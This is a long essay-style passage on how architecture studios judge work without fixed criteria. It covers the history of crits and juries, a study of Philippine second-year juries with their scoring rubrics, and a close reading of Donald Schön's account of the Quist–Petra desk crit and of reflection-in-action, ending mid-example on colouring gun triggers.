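# Design Critique and Reflection-in-Action as Ways of Judging Work Without Set Criteria

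## What a crit and a jury are, and what it means to judge without set criteria

Schools of architecture and design teach mostly by having students design things and then criticising the results. In a crit, short for critique, a designer presents work and critics respond by talking and drawing. Architects call it a desk crit when one teacher and one student discuss unfinished work. A jury is a panel, usually with outside critics, that discusses finished work and often grades it; many schools call the same event a final review. People use these terms loosely, and *When Students Become Critics* (Smith, 2020) treats review, crit and jury as the same thing.

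Nobody at an architecture jury has a complete list of what makes a building good, but the panel still reaches a verdict, gives some reasons for it, and expects the student to learn from them. Architects and researchers have argued for decades about how far to trust such verdicts.

### The studio

The word "studio" means both a room and the course taught in it. *Studio culture* (Conti, 2026), a doctoral thesis on the history of design teaching, opens with diary entries from three such rooms. At the University of Oregon in 2013, each landscape architecture student had a desk with a tack board and shelf, a stool and a locker. Most left their things there in the morning, went to lectures, and came back to draw at any hour. Working late one night, Conti found a classmate asleep under a desk, which turned out not to be unusual.

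A project starts with a brief, a short statement of what to design, for whom and on what sort of site. It might be for a branch library on a corner plot. The student then draws for weeks. The main drawings are the plan (the building cut through horizontally and seen from above), the section (the building cut through vertically) and the elevation (one outside face, seen straight on). Most students also build scale models. A project may take most of a term. The final-year project in Smith's study, at Liverpool John Moores University, ran for twenty weeks.

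During those weeks the teacher goes from desk to desk. Conti describes one desk crit in Ravenna in October 2010, at the start of a master's course. The teacher refused to discuss drawings on a tablet screen because he wanted paper that he and the student could both draw on. When he reached Conti's desk, he asked where the pencil was. He drew over the printed sheets with a thick, soft pencil, explaining some points and asking about others, until little of the original drawings was left. Then he asked, quite kindly, whether Conti had everything needed to carry on. Conti nodded but had no idea how to continue. A 1954 report on American architectural education, which Conti quotes, recommended a gentler approach, in which the critic may sketch for beginners but should soon move to discussing principles. According to the report, a skilful critic answers a question with another question until the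 student finds the answer.

Many schools hold an interim review partway through the project. It looks like the final jury held at the end, but leaves time to change the design.

### One student before a final jury

Santos, in *Examining the Value of Jury Critique for Architectural Design Studio Courses*, recorded how second-year juries ran at the University of the Philippines in the academic years 2016–17 and 2017–18. Students could present a finished design project, known locally as a "plate", only if they had submitted all required work on time. They presented it with boards and a scale model. The jurors were architects with four to 23 years of teaching experience who taught at the same college, but they had no part in the students' course and had not seen the designs develop.

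The student gets three minutes to explain her project. For the next twelve, the jurors ask questions and she defends her work. Santos observed that the jurors often remarked on how well the boards and models conveyed the design. Each juror then scores the project on a form, and her teachers score it too. At fifteen minutes each, a class of twenty takes five hours. Some jurors left early for other work or stepped out, so Santos's analysis left out every student who had not faced a full panel.

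Fifth-year students at the same college get an hour for their thesis: fifteen minutes to present, ten for the jury to inspect the boards and thirty-five for questions. Santos thought the second-year slot was too short for jurors to understand a design and recommended something closer to the thesis format. One juror suspected that a longer session would help the panel judge the proper grade. That is plausible, but all the second-year juries followed the same timetable, so the study could not test it.

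The layout of the room varies less than the timing. An opinion piece for the Ontario Association of Architects (OAA) describes students standing in front of their pinned-up drawings, facing a seated row of professors and practising architects, with the rest of the class behind. The student may have five minutes or less to sum up as much as twelve weeks of work. Smith notes that the row of tutors makes it hard for the other students to see the drawings, let alone join in.

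### From closed doors to an open room

Historians date the jury to 1795 at the École des Beaux-Arts, the state school of fine arts in Paris. For most of its early history, students did not attend. Architecture students at the École advanced by winning points in competitions. In Conti's account of the later nineteenth century, a student first sat alone in a cubicle and sketched a solution to the set programme, then spent up to two months developing the sketch in an atelier, a teaching workshop under an established architect whom the students called the patron. On the last day, students raced the finished sheets to the school by handcart, or *charrette*, a word architects still use for a final rush. A jury then judged the projects behind closed doors and gave medals, mentions, or a bare pass or fail, with no comments.

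Students received comments in the atelier, where the patron came two or three times a week and moved from table to table. They grouped silently behind him, and afterwards the older students interpreted his remarks for the rest. The desk crit descends from these visits, which were almost entirely talk, while the jury descends from a separate event that consisted almost entirely of a verdict.

Students probably began answering the jury later than the early nineteenth century, the date both Santos and Smith give. Santos relies on a 2010 article that itself relies on older histories. Conti's description of closed judging draws on a memoir by a student of the period, and Carlhian (1979), in *The Ecole des Beaux-Arts*, describes much the same thing from his own years at the school, mainly after the First World War. The projects were anonymous. After the jury had marked them, the school hung them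 all in one large room for two days, sometimes three hundred answers to the same problem, each with its verdict attached and its author's name revealed. Among the design exercises, only the final thesis included an oral examination by a jury. Conti writes that judging "gradually became a public event" in which students defended their work, and cites the 1954 American report. Students in the United States were therefore probably facing their juries by the middle of the twentieth century, though the exact date seems uncertain.

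The system had reached America well before that. Richard Morris Hunt became the École's first American student in 1845, and growing numbers followed. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology had an École-trained architect on its staff by 1868. In 1894 returning students founded the Society of Beaux-Arts Architects in New York, which later issued competition programmes to universities across the country. Even schools that rejected Beaux-Arts style kept much of the teaching method. Walter Gropius, who had founded the Bauhaus, the German modernist school, took over architecture at Harvard in 1937 and extended the design studio to every year of the course.

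### What the judges lack

An architect can apply dozens of standards to that branch library, such as whether daylight reaches the reading room, whether someone in a wheelchair can get to every floor, and whether the client can afford it. Carlhian's teachers firmly believed that rooms for people should have windows and that roofs should be pitched, because France is rainy and flat roofs leak. Architects who judge without explicit criteria can still use such standards, but they have no complete, weighted list, fixed before anyone saw the work, that settles how good the design is.

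In a bridge's load test, by contrast, engineers decide in advance how much weight to put on the span and how far it may bend. They then load it and compare the gauge readings with the limit. They should report the same result whether they find the bridge hideous or love it. The test works because it is limited to a narrow question, whether the bridge will carry the load. Whether it is a good bridge, in the right place and worth its cost, is a design question that the gauge readings don't help answer.

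Design often has rules that every project must obey, but they leave most of the judging undone. At the École, Carlhian reports, a jury declared a project *hors de concours*, out of the competition, if it exceeded the site, used the wrong scale, had a plan that did not match its section, or departed substantially from the sketch the student had made alone. Anyone could have checked most of these, but they did not determine which of the remaining projects should pass, and the jury failed about half. Two to five per cent won prizes or medals. One stated test for those honours was how closely the finished project followed the first sketch, which showed that the idea was the student's own but hardly that it was good. Afterwards, students went round the exhibition looking for "tips or formulas leading to success", trying to work out the jury's standard from its verdicts.

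The Philippine jurors did have a rubric, a scoring sheet with weighted criteria set before the work was made. For the first two semesters it had five categories worth 20 per cent each: concept, response to the site, elements of design such as line and massing, creativity, and a last one that combined craftsmanship with the oral presentation. In the third semester the teachers replaced it with ten categories worth 10 per cent each, hoping for a more accurate and detailed guide. But a juror who gave a project 16 out of 20 for creativity still had to decide, without help from the sheet, what creativity meant in a second-year design.

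The change of form also moved the weights, and a small invented example shows how much that can matter. Suppose project A earns 90 out of 100 for creativity and 60 for everything to do with presentation, project B earns 60 and 90, and both earn 75 on all the rest. On the five-part form creativity and presentation count 20 per cent each, so both projects score

0.2 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.6 × 75 = 75.

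On the ten-part form, creativity counts for 10 per cent, while boards, model and oral presentation together count for 30. Project A now scores 0.1 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.6 × 75 = 72, and project B scores 0.1 × 60 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.6 × 75 = 78. The designs and the marks in each category are the same, but a tie has become a six-point win for the better presenter. Deciding which form is right requires a prior view of how much good presentation should count against invention, and that view cannot come from the form itself.

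In the third semester, the jurors declined to mark approach, development and concept separately for the second project and gave one mark for all three. This was a small move towards holistic judgement, which means judging the work as a whole instead of adding up separate scores. A juror who ranks one library above another and only afterwards looks for the reasons is judging holistically.

### Tacit knowledge, reliability and validity

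Defenders of such verdicts often appeal to what Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, called tacit knowledge, which a person can use but cannot fully state. The standard example is recognizing a face. Most people can pick a friend out of a crowd but could not write instructions that would let a stranger do it. In the same way, an experienced architect may see that an entrance is in the wrong place before being able to say why. But a prejudice can feel the same to the judge, which is a problem for the person whose work is being judged.

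That is why people who study juries ask how reliable and valid the verdicts are. Reliability is how consistently different judges, or the same judge on two occasions, give the same work the same result. If one juror gives a library 85 and another gives it 60, the marks are unreliable. Validity is how well a judgement measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Jurors can agree on a mark that isn't valid. For example, all five may give the library 85 because the drawings are beautiful, even though readers cannot find the door.

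Reliability is much easier to measure than validity, since it takes only several sets of marks. Measuring validity requires an independent way to tell whether the design was good, and there is seldom one for student work, which nobody builds. Santos counted the jury's marks as valid when they did not differ significantly from the teachers' marks. But this compares two groups of judges, so it is a second test of reliability. It would establish validity only if the teachers were already known to be right, and Santos suspects that teachers who have watched a student work all term may find it hard to judge the output alone.

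Research plans raise the same difficulty. A reviewer can check a plan's arithmetic, budget and sample size, but can't use a preset list of criteria to decide whether the question is worth asking. Two plans may also be good for different reasons. AI systems now write research plans, and somebody has to decide which to carry out.

There are four positions on this kind of judging. Donald Schön, an American philosopher who studied how professionals work, held that a competent designer judges by changing the design and paying attention to what follows, and that this can be as rigorous as applying a rule. Defenders of the jury trust experienced people to look at the same work and argue about it in front of its maker. Opponents reply that juries mostly reward confident talk, handsome drawings and the taste their members already share. Advocates of written criteria think that judges who know what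 good work looks like should be able to describe it beforehand, so that students know what they are aiming at and outsiders can check the result.

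## How a designer judges a design in Schön's account

Schön's account of how designers judge rests mainly on one desk crit that lasted about twenty minutes. Schön (1983) prints much of the conversation and comments on it step by step in "Design as a Reflective Conversation with the Situation," the third chapter of *The Reflective Practitioner*. The student, whom he calls Petra, is designing an elementary school. Her teacher, whom he calls Quist, has given all twenty students in the studio the same brief and sloping site. It is early in the semester, and Petra is stuck after several weeks of work.

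### Petra's problem

Petra has brought a list of her difficulties, some drawings and a model of the slope. Her main difficulty is that she has tried to push the shape of the building into the contours of the land, and it won't fit. Schön points out that she assumes a building should follow the ground under it.

She has had better luck with the classrooms. Six separate rooms seemed too small to do much with, so she joined them in pairs to make three L-shaped blocks. She wanted bigger pieces, but the change also put first grade next to second, third next to fourth and fifth next to sixth, which suited her ideas about teaching. It gave her what she calls a "home base" and an outdoor area the children could use.

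Quist asks whether the drawing is to scale and which way is north. Then he lays a sheet of tracing paper over his student's sketches and draws on it as he talks. He often says "here", "this" and "that", which make sense only to someone watching the pencil. Schön had to work out from the surviving sketches what Quist was pointing at, and he drew some new ones to make the meaning clear.

### Quist's answer

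Petra has been asking what shape would suit the slope. Quist thinks the site is too "screwy" to give a design any order, so the order has to come from the building. He tells her to begin with "a discipline, even if it is arbitrary", because she can always break it open later. He has in mind a set of parallel lines, which her three L-shaped blocks already suggest when they stand side by side. So he asks how a regular row of blocks could sit on the slope. Schön calls such a change reframing, which means replacing the problem as set with a different one.

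Quist then works out the heights. The ground falls by at most fifteen feet from the top end of the highest classroom block to the bottom end of the lowest. Three level terraces, one for each block, would therefore sit five feet apart in height. If the classrooms are about ten feet high, which is reasonable, the roof of each lower block will rise five feet above the terrace behind it. Quist reckons that a child of this age is at most five feet tall. A child on the upper terrace would therefore stand beside a piece of building about her own height, and Quist sees that these places could be "nooks".

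Schön remarks that the idea depends on the five-foot drop between terraces, and two invented cases show why. If the ground fell only six feet over the three blocks, the terraces would be two feet apart. The roof of a ten-foot classroom would then stand eight feet above the next terrace, making a wall and no nook. If the ground fell thirty feet, the roof would lie level with the terrace above and shelter nobody. As the conversation reads, Quist divided a height by three and recognised what the result could do for a small child, without having set out to make nooks.

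The nooks open onto wider areas that also need designing, and the terraces need retaining walls. Quist suggests that walls or steps could lead down from one level to the next. They could go in either of two places, and he tells Petra to investigate which is better. Her drawings include a gallery, which she thinks of as a general passage. Quist proposes making it "a kind of garden", a soft area behind the hard-edged classrooms. Where he puts the kindergarten suggests where the administration should go. He notes that the arrangement now "works slightly" with the contours, so it partly achieves Petra's original aim, which he had stopped pursuing.

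Next Quist extends the gallery at its own level, so that people walking along it can look down into the space below, and he likes the result. He makes the cafeteria's shape less regular so that it can catch both summer and winter sun. Petra finds the gallery "awfully cute" but asks how people will get through the library. Quist replies that she should stop thinking of the auditorium as a hard-edged block. The printed dialogue does not make clear how this answers her question, if it does.

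At this point they stop to look. Petra says the scheme makes much more sense than her original shape. Quist points to the gallery, a passage that has become the main idea of the school, and tells her that "in a very minor way, that is the major thing". He compares it to the kind of device that the Finnish architect Alvar Aalto would invent to give a building some order.

A few minutes later Quist judges the position of the administration block by that idea. Petra remarks that his layout solves her problem with the block getting in the way of the gym. Quist objects much more strongly to a bad position for the block, which he says "just ruins the whole idea". He ends by telling her to draw and try different grids until the dimensions work. He also warns her that slopes can be steeper than they look on a drawing, since a driver on a ten-degree road thinks the car will never get up it.

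### Moves and back-talk

Each change that Quist draws is what Schön calls a move, a change made partly to see what follows from it. Schön thinks designers have to work this way because a building involves more choices, standards and connections between them than any model can include. A move therefore always has effects that the designer did not intend. *Reflective Conversation with Materials* (Schön and Bennett, 1996), an interview with Schön, gives the example of product developers at Gillette in the 1950s who honed razor blades twice to make them sharper. The sharper blades had more surface, so they corroded more easily. The developers then coated them with silicone to solve the problem they had created.

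Schön calls such unintended results back-talk when they teach the designer something. He distinguishes back-talk from ordinary feedback, such as a driver noticing that the car is drifting to the left, because back-talk changes the designer's idea of what he is making. 3M designed Scotch Tape for mending books, then found that customers were using it to wrap parcels, hang posters and put up their hair. Correcting the book-mending tape would not have dealt with these uses, so the company had to reconsider what the product was, and it went on to sell tape for setting hair, binding splints and marking roads. The discovery that the terraces come out at five feet is close to feedback, since it settles whether a particular height will do. The gallery's growth into the main idea is back-talk, because it changes what Quist thinks the school is about.

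Reflection-in-action is a practitioner's response to such a surprise while still at work. Schön says people do many things from tacit knowledge, without thinking about them, but when something unexpected happens they may start to think about what they are doing in time to change it. He compares designers with jazz musicians, who keep playing while they respond to an unexpected phrase from another band member. He distinguishes this from thinking back over a project afterwards, which he calls reflection on action. Quist notices what the gallery has become, says so, and carries on with the drawing without stopping to review the case.

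### Three questions about every move

In Schön's account, a designer judges a move by asking whether its consequences are desirable, whether it fits what earlier moves implied, and what new problems or potentials it has created. Quist never recites these questions, so the list is Schön's reconstruction of what Quist appears to be doing.

The terraces do well on all three counts. They produce nooks, which Quist thinks are good for children. They keep the parallel geometry that he chose a minute earlier. They leave Petra with retaining walls to place and give the gallery a change of level to mark. New problems do not count against a move as errors would. A designer might think better of the terraces after finding that they needed walls and that the walls could mark the levels.

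The question about earlier moves is the least familiar to people outside design. Schön describes a chain of "if … then" steps, which he calls a literal logic of design. Petra has chosen a site that relates to a nearby field, and the approach comes from a certain direction, so the gym has to go in a particular place. If the kindergarten goes here, the administration probably goes there. Schön observes that as the chain grows, Quist shifts from saying what "might" or "could" happen to saying what must. Quist can start with any geometry, but he then has to follow what it requires, at least until he decides to start again. No designer can follow every branch, so at some point the designer turns a "what if" into a decision and builds on it.

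Quist can also break the rule if he knows what he is doing. When he pulls the cafeteria out of its regular shape to catch the sun, he violates the geometry he has just told Petra to obey. He considers this an improvement because the geometry is already established, so a departure from it will look deliberate and serve a purpose. The three questions can therefore conflict. Here a desirable consequence outweighs an earlier implication. With the administration block, Quist cares more about protecting the whole idea than about anything else the block's position might offer. Schön gives no formula for settling such conflicts, which is consistent with his doubt that a finite model could contain all the considerations.

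### Where the standards come from

A designer needs some notion of what is good to judge whether a consequence is desirable. Schön finds it in architects' vocabulary, which he sorts into twelve "design domains", groups of terms used both to describe a building and to judge it. The domains are program and use, siting, building elements, organization of space, form, structure and technology, scale, cost, building character, precedent, representation, and explanation.

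Program and use, for instance, covers what people will do in the building. It includes the observation about a child's height and a comment that no city will plough a road as steep as one they were considering. Scale concerns how big the parts are relative to one another. Petra gave up her six little classrooms because of their scale, and Quist called the gallery "just the right scale". Form includes the shape of a block, the geometry of the whole, and what Schön calls the felt path, the experience of somebody walking through. Quist judges by the felt path when he imagines a person in the gallery looking down into the room below.

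Explanation is one of the domains in which Quist judges the design. He praises the gallery partly because it has a "verbal order" that Petra could explain to someone. He counts it as a merit that the designer can put the design's logic into words, which Petra will have to do before a jury at the end of term.

One move usually has effects in several domains. The retaining walls serve a structural purpose by holding up the earth and a formal one by showing people where the level changes. The gallery is an attractive space but makes it harder to see how people will get through the library. Many design words are ambiguous in this way, and Schön thinks this helps designers, because a term such as "wall" or "gallery" reminds them that they are deciding two things at once.

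Schön lists the domains without weights and takes the ones that come up as evidence of what Quist cares about at this stage. Quist and Petra talk a great deal about the arrangement of spaces, and fairly often about scale, form, use and the parts of the building. They mention precedent, structure and explanation once each, and never mention cost or building character. The Philippine juries' scoring form, by contrast, kept the same weights whatever the state of the design. Quist's attention evidently shifts with the work, and it would make little sense to estimate the cost of a school before its dimensions are fixed. Still, the number of remarks on each domain in a twenty-minute conversation is weak evidence of his priorities. Quist may have left out cost because it was too early, or because nobody was ever going to build Petra's school.

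### Judging the new problem

The three questions apply to a move within a problem. They do not settle whether Quist was right to change the problem, because a designer could make many excellent moves toward a silly aim. In chapter 5 of the same book, Schön addresses this by comparing Quist with a supervisor of a trainee psychotherapist. He says a practitioner judges a reframing by asking whether he can solve the problem he has set, whether he likes the result, whether he has made the situation coherent, whether the result agrees with his fundamental values and theories, and whether he has kept the inquiry moving.

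Of the five questions, whether Quist can solve his problem depends least on his opinion, and he mostly can. The row of blocks sits on the slope on three terraces with usable heights, and it fits the contours a little. He has not fixed the dimensions of the grid, which he leaves to Petra. Schön (1993), in *Learning to Design and Designing to Learn*, makes the point with a student called Rex, who was building with a set of plastic construction pieces. Rex had made a three-dimensional cross out of bricks and decided, purely as a matter of taste, to connect its six ends. None of the rigid pieces was the right length. He noticed that the set's tubes would bend, found that they were the wrong length too, and joined short ones to long ones until they reached. Rex's taste set the problem, but he had to try the pieces to find out whether he had solved it. Quist likewise chose parallels because he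 prefers them, but the fifteen feet are a fact about the hill.

Quist tells Petra several times that he likes the result. The nooks, the view from the gallery and the scale all please him. It is less clear how much his liking should count. In the interview with Bennett, Schön says that a good designer needs taste, and that he looks for it in his own doctoral students as a kind of "gyroscope", an ability to tell when they have something good. Students without it are mystified when a teacher criticises their work, because it looks fine to them. The ability takes years to develop, and Schön checks for it by judging whether a student's sense of quality is close enough to his own. Critics of the jury would object that this measures students against the teacher's taste without anyone checking that taste.

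Quist has a strong case that his design is coherent. Petra arrived with a layout that had nothing to do with the slope. By the end, he can explain the position of each main part in terms of another, and a misplaced office block would damage the whole. The question about values is harder for an outsider to answer, because Quist shows his values only in passing. He evidently believes that a design needs a governing geometry and that the designer should then soften it. His scheme does both, but this is weak evidence because he would hardly have drawn one that went against his own beliefs.

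The session moves Petra's inquiry forward. She came in unable to get past her first diagrams, and she leaves with a grid to calibrate, a middle area to size and a choice to make about walls and steps. This is probably the session's clearest success. Getting her moving again is also the easiest part to achieve, since almost any confident new suggestion will get a stuck student drawing.

The designer asks himself all five questions. A child, a head teacher or a builder might answer some of them differently, but Schön's list does not require anyone to consult these people. Quist does think about children, but he imagines them, using a general figure for their height.

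### A standard that appears during the work

Quist condemns the position of the administration block in the strongest words of the session. He could not have judged it this way when Petra sat down, because the gallery was then a minor passage and the only complaint about the administration was hers, that it blocked the way to the gym. Once the gallery became the main idea, the block could ruin it. Schön says in chapter 5 that the new whole supplies criteria for the rest of the designing, so the designer judges the work partly by a standard that the work itself produced.

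Only part of Quist's standard emerged during the session. Before he saw Petra's drawings, he already had general norms: people should be able to find their way, rooms should get sun, and nooks should suit the size of children. He must have brought his fondness for geometry with him too. The session added a judgment particular to this school, that these three terraces and this gallery belong together and that other parts should fit with them. A written criterion such as "the parts should form a coherent whole" would cover the case, and anyone could have written it before the term began. But a judge applying it would still have needed to see that the gallery held the school together, and nobody could see that until Quist had drawn it.

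The École des Beaux-Arts required students to commit to their main idea in their first sketch. Petra's main idea emerged after several weeks, on a sheet of tracing paper that someone else had laid over her drawings, and Schön would regard this as normal. In his 1992 talk, published as the paper in which Rex appears, he argues against Herbert Simon, the American economist and computer scientist, who described designing as a search through a space of possible solutions. According to Schön, designers construct that space themselves, by deciding what to notice and which relationships matter, and then look for solutions inside it.

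### Reviewing by redesigning

Quist shows Petra what is wrong with her scheme mainly by drawing a version that corrects it. He never gives the scheme a mark, and he says little about its strengths and weaknesses. A critic who only looked at her drawings could have told her that the building didn't fit the slope, which she already knew. Drawing lets Quist find out what the slope will allow and show her that a better design is possible.

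Quist's criticism also depends on his own solution. He tries one reframing, and it works well enough that he tries no other. He never explores whether Petra could have saved her original aim, perhaps by bending the row of classrooms along the contours or breaking it into smaller buildings. Schön says that another good designer might start from the site and its potentials and give less attention to the overall geometry. Such a teacher might have kept Petra's problem and solved it. So the session shows that Quist's problem was workable, but it is only weak evidence that Petra's was not.

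A student also has to learn something from the demonstration that she can use on her next project. Quist offers a few general remarks, but Petra mostly has to gather his standards from what he draws. He tells her to work from the single unit and from the whole at the same time, going back and forth between them, and says that she has done this "a couple of times stutteringly". When Petra remarks that you can look at a shape and know it's wrong but find it very hard to work out why, he answers that this is what she is there for.

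A game that Schön played with his students, adapted from one invented by the architect John Habraken and his colleagues, suggests how difficult it can be to infer the rule behind a design. One player builds something out of LEGO according to a private rule, a second silently continues it according to the rule he thinks he sees, and the first then decides whether the second has understood. In the round Schön describes, a computer scientist called Fred was trying to get odd angles out of a toy designed for right angles. Turid, an architect, concluded that the point was to have wheels that turned and had nothing built on them. Both descriptions fitted what Fred had made, and Schön thought that any such construction would fit an indefinite number of rules. Petra is better off than Turid, since Quist talks while he draws and she can ask him questions. But she could still leave with the rule "impose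 a parallel grid on a difficult site" when he meant something much more general, and Schön does not report what she did next.

### What one session can show

Roger Simmonds, rather than Schön, observed the studio session and made up the names Quist and Petra, according to a note in Schon and Wiggins's *Kinds of Seeing in Designing*. He did so for a study of architectural education that two deans, Maurice Kilbridge of Harvard and William Porter of MIT, directed in the mid-1970s. The Andrew W. Mellon Foundation funded the study in 1974, according to *Architecture Education Study, 1972-1982*, WorldCat's catalogue entry for its archive. The study began with curricula and the needs of the profession, then turned towards how students learn in the studio, and its final report came out in 1981. Simmonds was also Schön's doctoral student, and his MIT thesis, *Learning to learn and design* (1978),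 studied how students develop effective strategies in a graduate school of architecture. It may well draw on the same observations.

Readers of the 1983 chapter see the session through Simmonds's record and Schön's selection and commentary. A bracketed note replaces some of the exchanges, and the comment about ploughing the road appears in the list of domains but not in the printed dialogue. Schön also attributes thoughts to Quist that Quist did not voice. When he writes that Quist "becomes aware" of the gallery's importance, his evidence is that Quist pointed at it and called it the major thing. Quist may have just discovered this, but he may equally have seen it when he first drew the line and waited for a good moment to tell his student.

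Schön defines reflection-in-action as starting from surprise, yet Quist hardly ever seems surprised. Schön concedes that Quist "gives no hint of detecting and correcting errors in his own performance" and settles almost at once on a scheme that works. His explanation is that Quist has met many sites like this one and, like a chess master, no longer needs to play out every line. That is plausible, but it means that the main example of rethinking while acting is a man who doesn't visibly rethink much. Petra is the one whose expectations fail, when her building won't fit into the hill. When Schön retold the story to Bennett thirteen years later, he described one practised designer who sketches the building into the contours, finds to his surprise that they work against it, decides that the site is screwy and invents a geometry. Schön had merged Petra and Quist, since in the session she made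 the failed attempt and he supplied the geometry.

Schön also told Bennett about a case in which he and colleagues at MIT watched engineering students use a program called Growltiger. The students drew a beam or a bridge truss on the screen and specified its materials and load, and the program showed how far it would bend. Some of them were astonished by the results, for example when a structure became stiffer as they took material away, and went back to equations they already knew to work out why. There is better evidence of their surprise than of Quist's because the program displayed a figure that contradicted what they had expected. But they were learning how structures behave, which has a right answer that the program could calculate, while nothing on Quist's tracing paper could show in the same way that the gallery was a good idea.

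One well-described session can show that a skilled teacher sometimes judges like this, but not how common the practice is, whether less skilled teachers manage it, or whether students taught this way design better buildings. Schön goes further and suggests that the same process underlies all the schools of architecture and perhaps the other design professions. He argues that this is plausible because a designer with different priorities would still have to impose some order on a confusing situation and then find out what followed from it. His readers in architecture could compare this with their own experience, since many had spent years in studios like Petra's. The chapter mentions that her studio would end with a presentation to Quist and a jury of outside critics, but does not record what the jury thought of her design for the school.

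## Whether Schön's way of judging is rigorous

By the end of the session Quist liked his scheme for the school, and Petra thought it made much more sense than her own. Schön has to show that their judgment rests on more than being pleased with a drawing. He tries to do this in chapter 5 of *The Reflective Practitioner* by arguing that a designer who changes a scheme to see what follows is running an experiment, which can succeed or fail.

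### What Schön is arguing against

Schön uses "technical rationality" for the view that professional work applies established theory and technique to given ends. On this view, a civil engineer is rigorous because she knows what load the bridge must carry and uses equations that scientists have tested. An architect who prefers one gallery to another has no equations for that choice, so on the same view she must either find some science to apply or admit that this part of her job is a knack.

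Schön's main objection is that somebody has to decide what the problem is before anyone can apply a technique to it. In his example, engineers know a great deal about how to build a road, but which road to build depends on a confused mix of geography, money and politics that no branch of engineering can settle. If the finished road then wrecks a neighbourhood, the engineers again face a problem that engineering can't settle. He adds that techniques suit familiar types of case, while practitioners often meet a case that doesn't fit, or clients who want incompatible things.

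Designers had already tried a more formal approach. Ullmark (2011), in *Research and Design Practice*, recalls that after the Second World War the "Design Methods Movement" borrowed techniques from operations analysis to work from stated goals to the best solution. Practising designers were sceptical, and people who used the new tools paid more attention to timelines than to finding new solutions. Ullmark gives no figures to support this, and even if these methods were poor, better ones might be possible.

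Schön thinks technical problem-solving, such as an engineer's use of equations, belongs inside a wider kind of inquiry in which people also work out which problem to solve. To defend that inquiry as rigorous, he needs to explain how a designer could be wrong.

### Three kinds of experiment

Schön uses "experiment" broadly, for any action someone takes to see what it leads to. He describes three kinds, each with its own standard for success.

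In an exploratory experiment, a person acts without predicting anything, like a newcomer wandering around a strange neighbourhood. It succeeds if she discovers something.

In a move-testing experiment, a practitioner acts to bring about a particular change. A carpenter nails a board across a corner to steady a frame, and the frame either stops wobbling or doesn't. Many moves also have side effects. A parent who gives a crying child a coin may stop the crying but also teach the child to cry for money. So Schön asks both whether you get what you intended and "Do you like what you get?", taking all the consequences together. By the second question, a chess player who checkmates his opponent by accident has made a good move.

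Hypothesis testing, the kind of experiment scientists do, succeeds when the result fits one explanation and conflicts with its rivals. If a carpenter wonders what makes a frame steady and tries a board, then glue, then a thicker post, Schön thinks the carpenter's logic is the same as a researcher's, though his conditions are rougher.

Schön argues that in practice one action can explore, test a move and test a hypothesis at the same time. When Quist draws the row of classrooms stepping down the hill, he is exploring, and he comes across the nooks. He is also testing a move, since he wants the classrooms to sit on the slope, and testing the hypothesis that a set of parallel lines can bring order to this site.

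### When the designer has to think again

A scientist mainly wants to understand a situation, whereas a practitioner wants to understand it mainly in order to improve it. Schön therefore sorts the results of a move by whether they surprised the designer and whether the designer finds them desirable on the whole. The answers determine what happens to the move and the thinking behind it.

| Surprising? | Desirable? | The move | The thinking behind it |
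|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Fails | Mistaken, and needs work |
| Yes | Yes, or neutral | Stands | Mistaken or incomplete, but harmless for now |
| No | Yes, or neutral | Stands | Correct so far |
| No | No | Fails | Correct, since the designer foresaw the trouble |

Designers have the strongest reason to rethink their theory when a result is both unexpected and bad. If the nooks surprised Quist, the surprise was pleasant, so he could keep them without working out what he had failed to foresee. A designer who expected the retaining walls to cost too much, and found that they did, would have more reason to try a different move than to revise the theory.

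Schön therefore says a practitioner can stop testing explanations once a move has produced changes he finds satisfactory on the whole, or has given him a new understanding of the situation that sends the work in another direction. The practitioner doesn't have to rule out other explanations that might fit the result just as well. Schön calls this the logic of affirmation and says it sets the limits of rigour in practice.

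The rule makes sense for one building, but a designer who follows it may learn less than she thinks. Suppose an architect quietens a noisy reading room by hanging curtains and moving the issue desk. The readers are happy, so under the rule she can stop. But she doesn't know which change worked, so if the next library has no money for curtains, she can't tell whether moving the desk will be enough.

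A designer also breaks an ordinary rule of science by trying to make the hypothesis come true. Quist arranges the blocks until parallel lines suit the hill. Schön accepts this, and says the designer should try to make the situation fit the idea while staying open to evidence that it won't. Someone who ignored the evidence would be making a self-fulfilling prophecy. This norm is sensible, but it is hard to tell whether a designer has followed it, because two designers could produce the same drawing even if only one of them had been willing to give up the idea.

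Drawing makes it easier to keep the norm. Quist can sketch three terraces in a minute and abandon them, while a contractor who had cut them into the hillside would be much less willing to admit a mistake. Schön calls a drawing used this way a virtual world, a simplified stand-in for the real one where the designer can go slowly, undo things and leave out the weather and the builders. He thinks a rigorous designer must also know where the drawing misleads. Quist warns, for example, that a slope can be steeper than it looks on paper. He also can't learn from a drawing whether children will actually sit in the nooks.

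### Seeing one thing as another

Schön thinks the ideas tested in these experiments come from a practitioner's repertoire, the stock of past cases that he can bring to a new one. Quist's includes sites, buildings, old problems and the solutions he found for them. Schön says that Quist sees this sloping site as one he already knows, rather than looking up a rule for sloping sites, and may notice the resemblance before he can say how the sites are alike. Schön takes this idea of "seeing-as" partly from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who thought physics students learn to see a new problem as like one they have already solved.

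The best illustration is in chapter 6. Some product developers had made a paintbrush with synthetic bristles, and it put the paint on in blobs. They noticed that natural bristles had split ends, so they split the ends of the synthetic ones, but neither this nor changing the thickness of the bristles helped much. Then one of them remarked that a paintbrush is a kind of pump. This drew their attention to the spaces between the bristles, through which the painter forces paint by bending the brush. They then noticed that the natural brush bent in a gradual curve, while the synthetic one bent at more of an angle. When they found ways to make the synthetic brush curve, some of the new brushes gave a smoother flow.

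Comparing a paintbrush to a pump helped the researchers decide what to look at and change, but it did not show that they were right. They still had to paint with the new brushes. Schön insists that a practitioner has to find out by acting whether a new way of seeing is any good.

Schön says much less about how people build up a repertoire, as the architect Ullmark complains. Ullmark describes his own as a set of "formats", such as the basilica, which a designer can stretch or shrink within limits while it remains a basilica. The format gives him a quick start. As he adds the project's detailed demands, they eventually distort the format, and he replaces it with one that suits the project better. With each round he knows more about the situation. This fills a gap in Schön's account and suggests how an architect might discover that an idea is wrong without anyone telling him. However, it is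 only one architect's report, and it does not show that the last format he settles on is a good one.

### The colour of a gun trigger

In another case in chapter 6, engineering students tried to get the right colour on gun triggers. Gunmakers have long coloured steel by packing it in charred bone, heating it and plunging it into water. People can follow this recipe without knowing which parts of it matter, but anyone who wants to change it needs to know. The students investigated both the cow bone and the oxygen dissolved in the water.

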